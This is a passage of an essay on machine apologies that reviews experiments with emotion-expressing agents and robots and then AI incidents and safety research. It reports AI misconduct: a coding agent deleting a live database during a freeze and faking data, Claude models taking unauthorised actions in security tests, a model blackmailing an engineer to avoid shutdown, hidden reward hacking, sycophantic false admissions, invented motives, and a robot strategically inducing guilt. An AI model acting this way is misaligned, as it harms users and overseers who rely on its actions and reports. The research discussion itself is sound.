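In *Agent or Avatar?*, the cooperative face made a significant difference only when people believed a human was behind it. De Melo and colleagues conclude that a face has more influence when people attribute it to a human. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence. The gap between the two faces was 18 percentage points for supposed humans and 10 for programs, and with only about 20 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference.

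All the opponents were programs, including those presented as human. The deception may not have been very convincing, because players rated the supposed humans only a little more human-like than the opponents presented as programs (4.9 against 4.1 out of 7). The results cover only 84 of the 126 students who took part, because the others never saw both expressions.

*Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence from a larger experiment. Its 281 participants each played three rounds against each of 18 opponents, half of them supposedly human. The software made the participant's first two choices against each opponent so that everyone saw the important expressions, and the participant made only the third.

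People cooperated most with opponents whose faces showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, less with opponents whose faces stayed neutral, and least with those that showed joy after exploiting them. Programs gained from the cooperative expressions, but people still cooperated more with supposedly human opponents when both showed cooperative or neutral faces. When the faces were competitive, people cooperated equally little with both.

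The researchers in the 2018 experiment also varied how they described the game, without changing the payoffs. With the payoffs from 2011, for example, one could describe cooperating as giving the other player 5 points and keeping none, and defecting as giving 2 and keeping 2. Or one could describe cooperating as keeping 5 points, and defecting as keeping 7 and taking 3 from the other player. The totals are the same, but the second description draws attention to exploitation. People cooperated more when the description emphasised cooperation and less when it emphasised exploitation, and this effect was independent of the effect of the faces. A company might therefore get more cooperation by explaining a task differently, without making its robot look sorry.

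Badly chosen emotions can also reduce cooperation. *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey, 2019) tested an agent called Aria on 117 people, who earned real money. In each of 25 rounds, each player could either give two coins to the other or take one. Depending on the group, Aria showed emotions that fitted the game, emotions picked at random from a list of 20, or no emotions.

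Players cooperated most when Aria's emotions fitted the game. They cooperated significantly more than when her emotions were random, but not significantly more than when she showed none. Aria also had few occasions for regret, because she took a coin only if the player had done so twice in a row. An agent that patient is probably easy to cooperate with, whatever emotions it shows.

### When the moves contradict the face

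A tit-for-tat player at least behaves as if it regretted exploiting someone, because it cooperates in the next round. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, tested how people respond when an opponent's expressions are cooperative but its moves are exploitative. In the study, 321 people played 20 rounds against an opponent that used either a generous or an extortionate strategy and showed either cooperative or competitive expressions.

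The generous opponent always cooperated after the player cooperated, and sometimes after the player defected. The extortionate one began by defecting and always defected after the player defected. After exploiting a cooperative player, it defected again in the next round 46% of the time, even if it had looked sorry.

People cooperated significantly more with the generous opponent when its expressions were cooperative, but the extortionate opponent's expressions made no detectable difference. People also considered cooperative expressions less genuine when they came from the extortionate opponent.

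Cooperation changed by about 31 percentage points overall with the opponent's strategy and by about 10 with its facial expressions. More than half of the expressions' effect came through players' expectations about whether the opponent would cooperate, as reverse appraisal predicts. It is less certain that expressions matter more with a generous opponent. The standard test of that difference fell just short of significance, although a more specific test that de Melo and Terada had planned supported it.

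The players in this experiment thought their opponents were human, so the results may overstate how much showing regret would help a machine. But there is no obvious reason why people would be more patient with a machine that kept exploiting them. The finding also agrees with the evidence from Uber, whose riders responded badly to a third apology after a third late trip.

People's scepticism gives them some protection against machines that use expressions strategically. Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017), in *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, recorded pairs of people playing ten rounds over a video link. They trained a program to predict one player's next move, and it predicted better when it also had data on the other player's facial expressions. They then used the program to plan moves and expressions that would achieve a goal, such as the highest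 possible score for one player. A machine with that goal would show regret whenever doing so raised its score. If it exploited people openly and often, they would probably stop responding to its expressions, but it might do better by defecting only in the last few rounds.

### A robot that admits its mistakes to a team

A machine that admits its mistakes might also change how people treat one another. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 153 people in 51 teams, each with three humans and a Nao robot. The teams played 30 rounds of a tablet game about building railway routes. A round succeeded only if all four players completed their tracks, and the researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice.

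In some teams the robot made a "vulnerable" remark after every round, such as "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." In others it gave neutral facts, such as the percentage of rounds the team had won, and did not acknowledge its mistakes. In the rest it was silent after each round.

People who played with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra conversation was between humans. Across all the teams with a vulnerable robot, people spent 178 minutes talking to each other and 24 talking to the robot. They also described their teams as more fun and positive, but not more supportive, than people in the other teams did.

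This can't all be credited to the apologies, because the robot also told jokes and personal stories, including one about its undefeated soccer team. It made only two mistakes in 30 rounds, so most of its remarks can't have been confessions of its own failures. A cheerful robot that never apologised might have got people talking just as much.

People who talk more do not necessarily cooperate more. The experiment was not a good test of whether the teams worked better, because the researchers had fixed when each player would fail. Traeger and colleagues cite an earlier, more limited study with the same game, in which a vulnerable robot made people more likely to explain their own mistakes and console their teammates. Consoling a teammate is a way of helping them, so this is closer to pro-social behaviour than talking more is.

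A robot's support can also reduce the support people give each other. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, a robot gave verbal support to the outsider in a team where the other two humans formed an ingroup. The outsider contributed more to the conversation, but the two insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small verbal signals that show someone is listening. The robot offered support rather than apologies, but people might similarly leave apologising to a robot that apologised often.

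### Getting people to help with a correction

A good apology can invite the other person to help put things right. When a robot mishears someone, for example, the quickest solution may be for that person to speak more clearly. *Who Is Responsible for a Dialogue Breakdown?* (Uchida, Minato and colleagues, 2019) describes a strategy for inviting such help and a test of it with Erica, a Japanese android.

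When a conversation first broke down, Erica apologised for not hearing and asked the user to repeat themselves. If it broke down again, she asked the user to speak more clearly, and after that she alternated between blaming herself and blaming the user. Uchida and colleagues based this on reciprocity, expecting that people who had just received an apology would be more willing to accept their share of the responsibility. If the failures continued, Erica sighed and sounded annoyed, with herself or with the user, to make the user feel guilty.

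In a published sample conversation, Erica asks a man to speak more loudly, then tells him that he is easy to understand when he speaks clearly. He apologises to her.

The strategy made users more aware of their share of the responsibility without reducing their motivation to continue. But it did not significantly reduce the number of conversation breakdowns compared with a control condition. Kureha cites this experiment as evidence that robot apologies help to avoid breakdowns, but the result does not support that claim.

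The experiment also doesn't show what the apologies contributed, because Erica's strategy combined them with criticism and displays of annoyance. Making users feel guilty is a further problem because, according to Uchida and colleagues, breakdowns usually happen when the robot understands language poorly. A user who enunciates carefully and still isn't understood is trying to make up for a fault that wasn't theirs.

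Sometimes it may be better not to mention the failure at all. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* describes a study in which Bohus and Rudnicky compared ten ways for a spoken conference-room booking system to recover when it had not understood someone. The most successful was to move on to the next part of the task without acknowledging the problem, as people often do with each other. The next best were to explain the situation in full, including what the user could say, and to give only the list of things the user could say.

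These results come from an older system and a simple task. Moving on is reasonable if the system has missed a word and can get the information another way. But if it has misunderstood a medical question, the user needs to know about the mistake, and correcting it matters more than keeping the conversation smooth.

### Forgiveness

Kureha observed in 2023 that experiments had shown that robot apologies can restore trust, but that nobody had yet established whether they promote forgiveness. Many studies of trust repair that seem relevant to forgiveness do not measure it. Forgiving someone means giving up resentment towards them, while trusting them means expecting them to do well in future, so a person can forgive a robot for a mistake and still not trust it with the same task.

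Cooperating after a defection doesn't prove forgiveness. A player who cooperates with a regretful tit-for-tat opponent may have forgiven it, or may only have noticed that cooperation earns more points.

*Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) reports that people's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depended on their opponent's initial reputation, past behaviour and emotional expressions. The expressions also influenced how people updated the opponent's reputation. Depending on the expression, people could forgive an opponent who had defected or punish one who had cooperated.

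Giving a defector a better reputation could be sensible if its emotional expression helps to distinguish an accident from a deliberate betrayal. Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression*, likewise describe emotional expressions as helping to correct errors. Still, a better reputation reflects a judgement about the defector's conduct, which someone can make while remaining angry.

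Other research has measured forgiveness more directly, but not forgiveness of machines. In the workplace studies of apologies written with AI, for example, participants decided whether to forgive a human colleague.

A direct test would need a machine that had caused people a real loss. It could apologise to half of them and only correct its mistake for the rest. Researchers could then ask whether people were still angry, and let them spend their own money to withdraw a complaint or make one. They would have to ask separately about the machine and the company behind it, because someone who had lost $130 might strongly resent Microsoft but not Copilot.

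## Whether a machine that says sorry behaves better afterwards

Someone who keeps using a chatbot after it gives them bad advice needs to know whether it will repeat the mistake. A friend's apology gives some indication, because the friend will usually still remember it next week. How well a language model's apology predicts its later behaviour depends on how the model produces the apology and on what carries over to later conversations.

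A language model writes its reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers also train it to produce the kinds of replies that human or automated raters score highly. People tend to answer an angry complaint with an apology, so an apology is a very likely continuation, and the model can write one without checking what it did.

In 2025 Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, complained to ChatGPT about things it had never done, and it apologised for them. When she wrote in a new conversation that it had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, it apologised for overlooking the giraffe's lack of "opposable thumbs". It also apologised for telling her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, and assured her that a fleet of robotic ducks was about to lead the dinosaurs away.

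ChatGPT may have been playing along with an obvious joke, so Shane also tried a sober complaint: that it had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season, which it had not. ChatGPT replied that it had given her timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. Shane points out that the promise would not affect her next conversation or anyone else who asked about radishes.

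Shane's conclusion that all apologies from chatbots are meaningless is too strong for newer models, at least when they have access to the facts. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost only for their own defections. But an apology can accurately reflect what a model did without helping to predict what it will do next.

### What can carry a lesson forward

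A model's replies depend on its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and on the text it is working from. An ordinary conversation changes only the text, so anything the model "learns" from a mistake has to be in the conversation, in notes the software saves, or in the weights of a later version.

| Where the lesson is | Who can benefit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | This user, until it ends | The model may lose track of it in a long exchange |
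| Saved memory | This user, in later conversations | The note may be false, or the model may ignore it |
| Later training | Everybody who uses the new version | Developers may reward the wrong thing |

Suppose a chatbot gives a recipe in American cups to someone who only has kitchen scales, then writes, "I'm sorry, I'll use grams from now on." That sentence becomes part of the text the chatbot continues from, which makes it more likely to use grams in the next recipe. But "I'll use grams from now on" would presumably have the same effect without "I'm sorry". Researchers could check by running the same conversation a few hundred times with the apology and a few hundred times without it, keeping the promise to use grams in both.

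Saved memory lasts longer, but it can also preserve mistakes. If ChatGPT had saved a note that radishes need early sowing, it might have given Shane better advice the following spring. But if it had saved her complaint as a fact, it would have treated an event that never happened as real in later conversations.

Only training can improve a chatbot's answers for every user, and its effect depends on what developers reward. A chatbot rewarded for high ratings, like a household robot rewarded for its user's good mood, could learn to apologise nicely and go on giving bad advice about radishes. The advice will improve only if somebody notices that it is wrong and rewards a better answer. Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can commit itself to reform, but its developer can reform it without that commitment.

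### Apologising for a correct answer

A chatbot sometimes behaves worse after an apology because its first answer was right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots factual questions and challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a chatbot apologizes that readily, its apology is evidence only that someone challenged its answer.

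In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues disputed three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often giving way helped. The chatbots switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. A chatbot that never backed down would have avoided the harmful switches but also lost the helpful ones, which were more common in this test, so a good chatbot has to tell sound objections from unsound ones.

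Developers can reduce sycophancy by retraining a model, and part of that work can now be automated. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that look for ways to retrain another model. The agents worked on ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and tried to raise its scores on safety tests without making it less capable.

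The best methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvement carried over to a test that the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, found less effective methods for the same tests. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that a test can already measure. Agreeing with a mistaken user is fairly easy to measure, because the tester knows the right answer. It would be harder to measure whether a model apologises too readily for something like a tactless remark, because people disagree about whether the model did anything wrong.

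### An agent that deleted a database

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run programs on their own, can do more damage than a chatbot that only gives advice. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit. By the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, it had written an apology email at his request, and he thought the email contained lies or half-truths. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

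In a very contrite account, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment" and wrote "I violated your explicit trust and instructions", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent had fabricated data to cover up the error.

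The agent confessed accurately to the deletion but was wrong about the remedy. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent about the rollback because it was frank about its own fault, he might have given up on the data. The OECD entry still describes the loss as permanent.

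Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduces, that the company had started separating development databases, which are copies used for testing, from the production databases that customers depend on "to prevent this categorically". An agent that can reach only the copy can't delete the original, however it behaves. Fortune also lists changes to the product, including a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

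These safeguards would have worked equally well if the agent had shown no remorse, and without them, even a very remorseful agent could have deleted another database. They also protected only Replit's customers. The technologist Jack Vanlightly recounts that a few days later, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was just trying it out.

A barrier stops only the kinds of harm its builders anticipated, so developers also try to change the model. Anthropic had to do both in 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In three incidents, an outside testing company had given the models internet access through a configuration mistake. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

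Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. To reassure people, the company described changes it had made over the previous month and plans for an independent review. Someone deciding whether to trust the models again could learn more from those changes than from an apology by Claude.

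### Asking a model why it did it

After a failure, people often ask a model to explain itself, and the explanation can sound like part of an apology. An experiment that Anthropic published in October 2025 suggests that such explanations can be unreliable. Brinsa's *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* describes how the researchers made Claude write "bread" in the middle of an answer where it did not belong. When they asked about the word, Claude usually apologised and called it an accident.

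The researchers then inserted the idea of bread into Claude's internal activity from before the answer and asked again. This time Claude said it had meant to use the word, supposedly because it had been thinking of a short story.

The visible conversation was the same both times, so Claude's replies depended on more than that text. Claude was in some way checking the word against its earlier activity, so Shane's comparison with improvised theatre doesn't quite fit. But the check was easy to fool, and Claude invented the motive. In a related test, the best model noticed a planted idea only about 20% of the time.

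It is safer for a model to explain itself from a written record. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (December 2026), Lundqvist described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write material for training another model to accept correction. Claude added an exception he had not asked for, which let the other model refuse changes it found abhorrent. The training then failed on this point.

When Lundqvist pressed it, Claude eventually gave the date it had added the clause and wrote that "it was not your request". It said that its notes and the transcript contained no reason for the clause, then offered a likely one. This is a single anecdote, and Claude made the admission only after Lundqvist had found the problem. But the reply separates what was on record from what Claude was guessing. Replit's agent failed to do this when it announced that a rollback was impossible.

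### Training a model to confess

Developers would prefer models to tell the truth without being pressed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misbehaviour.

The model first answers the user as usual. A further message prompts it to write a confession, a separate report that the user need not see. The report lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. During training, a second model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

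In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count properly, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which might persuade a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to follow this instruction and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unreported must be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those without a violation. If the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in only a tenth of the cases, it failed to confess to 44%. OpenAI found that most of the missing confessions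 were due to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake.

The researchers also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit this grader, and its answers got worse, as judged by a stronger one. Its confessions improved, although the grader that scored them was just as easy to fool. By the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations, apparently because admitting to a trick was an easier way to score well than inventing a convincing story.

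So the model became more honest about its conduct as that conduct got worse. Regret, if it is any use, makes an act less likely next time, whereas a confession that developers reward for accuracy leaves the act as attractive as before. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare such confessions to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for what it did.

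The separation is deliberate, because if developers used confessions to punish the model in training, it would have a reason to stop confessing. Between people, an apology is often believable because the person apologizing takes on a burden, as when Bob offers to clean the cupcake factory. A model's confession is instead believable because the model has nothing to gain by lying.

Such a report can still prevent harm if somebody acts on it. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20 of 100 programs, confesses to 18 of them, and mistakenly confesses to 4 programs that are fine. A reviewer who checks only those 22 programs will catch 18 of the 20 shortcuts. OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The model behaves no better than before, but far fewer of its faults reach the customer.

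According to press reports that Brinsa cites, the Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah has considered something like Catholic confession for AI models, partly to shape how they behave afterwards. OpenAI's results don't show that confession would do this, because its method was never meant to change the model's other behaviour.

### When training changes only the words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one Google training run, a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly affected this written reasoning as well as the answers. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

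*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on how a model's hacking changed during a run. Words connected with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader might have mistaken the drop in hacking-related words for reform.

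Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose in line with those features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. This was a small run that Google did not use for any product, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

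The experiment was about reasoning rather than apologies, but a company that rewarded contrite language would run a similar risk of changing only what the machine says.

### When training changes conduct

Training a model on text about the reasons for acting well can also improve its behaviour. Anthropic had found that some of its models would do serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

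The most obvious method was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant gave these reasons in the answer a user would see, not in hidden reasoning.

The researchers needed far less data when they used examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, without being tempted to do anything itself. Three million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resists temptation, and lowered the rate to about 1%. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude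 should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19%.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes the remaining faults harder to find. Developers might likewise overlook other faults in a chatbot that had learned to handle one well-known complaint perfectly.

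A difference in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with Google's. Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning something it could still benefit from doing, while Anthropic's examples connected a choice with the reasons for it. If that difference matters, examples of good apologies might improve conduct too, provided the assistant in them works out why its mistake mattered and then does the job differently. An example that only says "I'm so sorry for the frustration" would teach the model very little about how to avoid causing it. Kutasov and colleagues did not test apologies, so this is only a reasonable guess.

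A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed how the models were supposed to behave. Two models that then received identical training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had first been trained on. Training on the same thousand apologies might therefore teach one model to avoid harming people and another to keep them happy.

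Anthropic's researchers don't think the problem is solved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's team showed that some training generalises surprisingly well, but they tested older models in fictional dilemmas. Lindsey describes a wider range of situations, including real incidents in which AI systems tried to cover up forbidden actions.

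He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, it becomes harder to check whether what it writes about its mistakes matches how it made them. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

### Emotion-like states inside a model

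Brinsa describes a speech at the Vatican in May 2026 in which Olah said that Anthropic's researchers keep finding internal states that function like joy, fear and grief, and that he does not know what this means.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to use blackmail in a fictional dilemma and to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening the calm pattern made it less likely to do either.

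Such a pattern is a little like the guilt variable in Arkin's simulated robot, except that nobody programmed it. If a similar pattern represented guilt and made a model more careful, an apology that reflected it would be some evidence that the model would act more carefully afterwards. But remorse is useful between people largely because it outlasts the conversation. The text a model is processing activates these patterns, so they would not carry over from one conversation to the next.

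The words are also an unreliable guide to the patterns. In some cases, the model with the stronger desperation pattern cheated more often while its writing stayed calm and methodical. Presumably a model could also write a distraught apology with no corresponding state behind it.

### What developers ask of a model that has made a mistake

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would. It also says Claude can do this without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more weight on accuracy under pressure. It tells models not to flatter users, and not to change the facts in an answer because of how a user phrased the question.

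By either standard, ChatGPT handled the radish exchange badly. It could have told Shane that it saw no earlier advice in the conversation, and then explained when to sow radishes. That reply would have informed her better without expressing remorse.

An ordinary chatbot can do little to learn from its mistakes, as Anthropic asks, because it usually loses what it learns when the conversation ends. Most of the learning falls to the company, which can find the fault and retrain the model. The constitution seems to partly reflect this division of labour, since, as Brinsa notes, it names Anthropic as the party "ultimately responsible" for Claude.

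The advice against self-flagellation may also have a practical benefit. If desperation makes a model more likely to cheat, a user who berates a coding agent until it grovels may make its next piece of work worse. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the desperation pattern directly and did not test the effect of berating a model. But a coding agent that calmly reports a deleted database, and stops work until somebody has checked the backups, at least does not add to the damage.

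## Deception, misplaced trust and who answers for the harm

Replit's agent wrote that it had violated Jason Lemkin's trust, but only the company could refund him. When a machine apologises, somebody else usually has the money, the records and the power to change the product. Kureha worries that the apology will lead people to overlook that person or company.

### How an apology can shift the blame

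His argument has five steps:

1. Whoever apologises for something accepts responsibility for it.
2. Present-day robots cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. When a robot apologises, people nevertheless come to hold it partly responsible.
4. This obscures the responsibility of the developers, operators and companies behind the robot, which does harm.
5. So people should not make robots apologise, at least until robots can bear responsibility.

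The second step relies on familiar philosophical reasons, such as a robot's inability to suffer punishment. The third is a claim about psychology. Kureha cites studies in which people held robots responsible, though less responsible than a person, and a review suggesting that this depends partly on how aware, free and human-like the robot seems. He conjectures that a well-timed apology could plausibly make a robot seem more responsible.

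The harm in the fourth step is mostly that improvements don't get made. A company that leaves the apology to its robot hasn't admitted what it did wrong or committed itself to changing anything. Kureha adds that human apologies might come to mean less if people heard robots apologise all day.

One could object that blaming a robot need not reduce the blame on its maker. Kureha accepts that a company and its robot could apologise together, but thinks the company's share of the blame might still look smaller. Companies also have a reason to let the machine take the blame. In the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, people liked a voice assistant better when it seriously apologised for its own mistake than when it blamed the engineers.

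Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does, because nobody fully controls it. They call this a "responsibility gap". Kureha replies that robots like the android Erica are not autonomous enough to create one, and that if no single person is clearly at fault, the organisation should accept responsibility. His point about autonomy doesn't cover a coding agent that works alone for hours, but his view that the organisation should accept responsibility still applies, and Replit's chief executive more or less did so.

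### Erica and Tay

Kureha doesn't think the argument rules out every robot apology. When Erica says sorry for mishearing someone, the only harm her developers have done is to make that person repeat a sentence. They don't owe anybody an expression of regret for that, so it hardly matters if the apology misdirects the blame. Kureha compares this to a robot that praises itself for a good conversation, which gives credit to the wrong party but leaves nobody much worse off.

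His contrasting case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that spread hate speech in 2016 after malicious users urged it to. Microsoft apologised and admitted it had not tested Tay adequately against this kind of abuse. If Tay had apologised instead, people might have blamed the chatbot and overlooked Microsoft's poor testing.

Kureha therefore decides case by case, looking at how badly the people behind the machine have behaved and how far its users hold it responsible. Copilot's apology for the lost $130 is somewhere in between, because the loss was more serious than having to repeat a sentence, but nobody knows whether Microsoft did anything wrong.

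Kureha's test judges cases one at a time, which is a weakness when a machine has many users. One misheard sentence is trivial, but a product that mishears everybody with a certain accent has a serious fault that its makers ought to answer for, even though each of its polite apologies would pass the test.

Erica is also a less innocent example than she seems, because her apologies were part of a strategy to get users to share the blame.

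Kureha suggests building a robot that never apologises, even when it would be rude not to, so that people question their own bad habits of apologising. He admits that he doesn't know how to design one that users would accept.

### Whether a display of remorse deceives

Suppose a care robot fails to remind an old man to take his evening pill. The next morning it lowers its eyes and tells him, "I'm so sorry. I feel terrible about this. It won't happen again."

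Sparrow and Sparrow (*In the hands of machines*, 2006) would object to this apology. They argue that when people feel cared for by a robot, it is nearly always because they are mistaken about what the robot is. They think this is bad partly because we have a duty to see the world as it is, so letting ourselves be fooled is a minor moral failure, and encouraging the mistake in others is worse.

The other reason is that most of us want to be loved and cared for, not merely to believe that we are. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it. Similarly, the old man may want somebody to mind that he missed his pill. If nobody does, the robot has given him a false belief instead, and he may stop looking for a person who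 would mind.

Kureha considers the duty to see the world accurately too demanding, because ordinary human apologies violate it all the time. The second reason is stronger, but it applies only if the man wants the robot to have feelings and believes that it does. He might know that it feels nothing and play along, as the make-believe defence supposes. If he only wants a reliable reminder, the dangerous part of the apology is the promise "It won't happen again".

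Sparrow and Sparrow would let older people decide whether robots should care for them. They propose giving a representative group time to question both roboticists and critics before voting. They insist that the choice include realistic alternatives, such as more expensive human care, because almost anyone would prefer a robot to no help at all. The group could also consider whether a robot should claim to feel terrible or only report the missed pill.

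### Three kinds of deception in one apology

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks that critics confuse different kinds of deception. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, and this serves some further purpose. The purpose may belong to the robot or to somebody behind it. He distinguishes three kinds, all of which could occur in the care robot's apology:

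| Kind of deception | What it misrepresents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something outside the robot | The robot blames a power cut that never happened |
| Superficial state | A capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | It claims to "feel terrible" but feels nothing |
| Hidden state | A capacity or inner state that the robot has and conceals | It lowers its eyes as if ashamed, but goes on filming with a hidden camera |

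Danaher judges the robot's invented power cut by the same rules as a human lie. It would be wrong for a human carer to make up a power cut to avoid blame, so it is wrong for the robot too.

Danaher usually doesn't count the second kind as deception, because his ethical behaviourism holds that consistent behaviour is the best evidence anyone can have of another's feelings. On this view, "I feel terrible" is deceptive only if it conflicts with the rest of the robot's behaviour. If the robot forgets the pill again on Tuesday and Thursday, and lowers its eyes each time, Danaher can call its remorse false without looking inside the machine.

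Danaher considers hidden filming the most serious of the three and calls it betrayal. He takes the idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, such as buying a coffee, from "thick" ones, such as friendship, which rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks a companion robot can enter a thick relation with its user, partly because companies sell it for that purpose. If it then spies on the user, it breaks a duty of loyalty that a coffee-making robot would not have.

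Sparrow and Sparrow would reply that the old man never had a friend who could betray him, but they could still condemn the spying as an invasion of privacy and a deception by the company. So one can reject Danaher's account of friendship with robots and still agree with him about the camera.

Danaher also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send. A manufacturer may have written the care robot's apology to stop the man's family from cancelling a subscription. That would give the family a reason to check whether anyone had fixed the reminders, though it wouldn't make the apology false.

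### Judging deception by its harm

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver. In their view, if an old man believes a robot cares about him, he has been deceived, even if nobody intended it. They point to people with dementia who mistake a therapy doll for a real baby and give up their bed so that it can sleep well, although the doll's makers only meant to make a toy.

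Sharkey and Sharkey don't think deception is always wrong. They ask what it is likely to do to individuals and society, and describe two main dangers. People may neglect human relationships because a robot seems to care, or they may give a robot decisions that it isn't competent to make.

By this test, the care robot's apology is harmless if the man is amused by it and his daughter sets an alarm on his phone, but it does harm if she stops her evening calls because the robot seems conscientious, or if he starts trusting it with his insulin doses.

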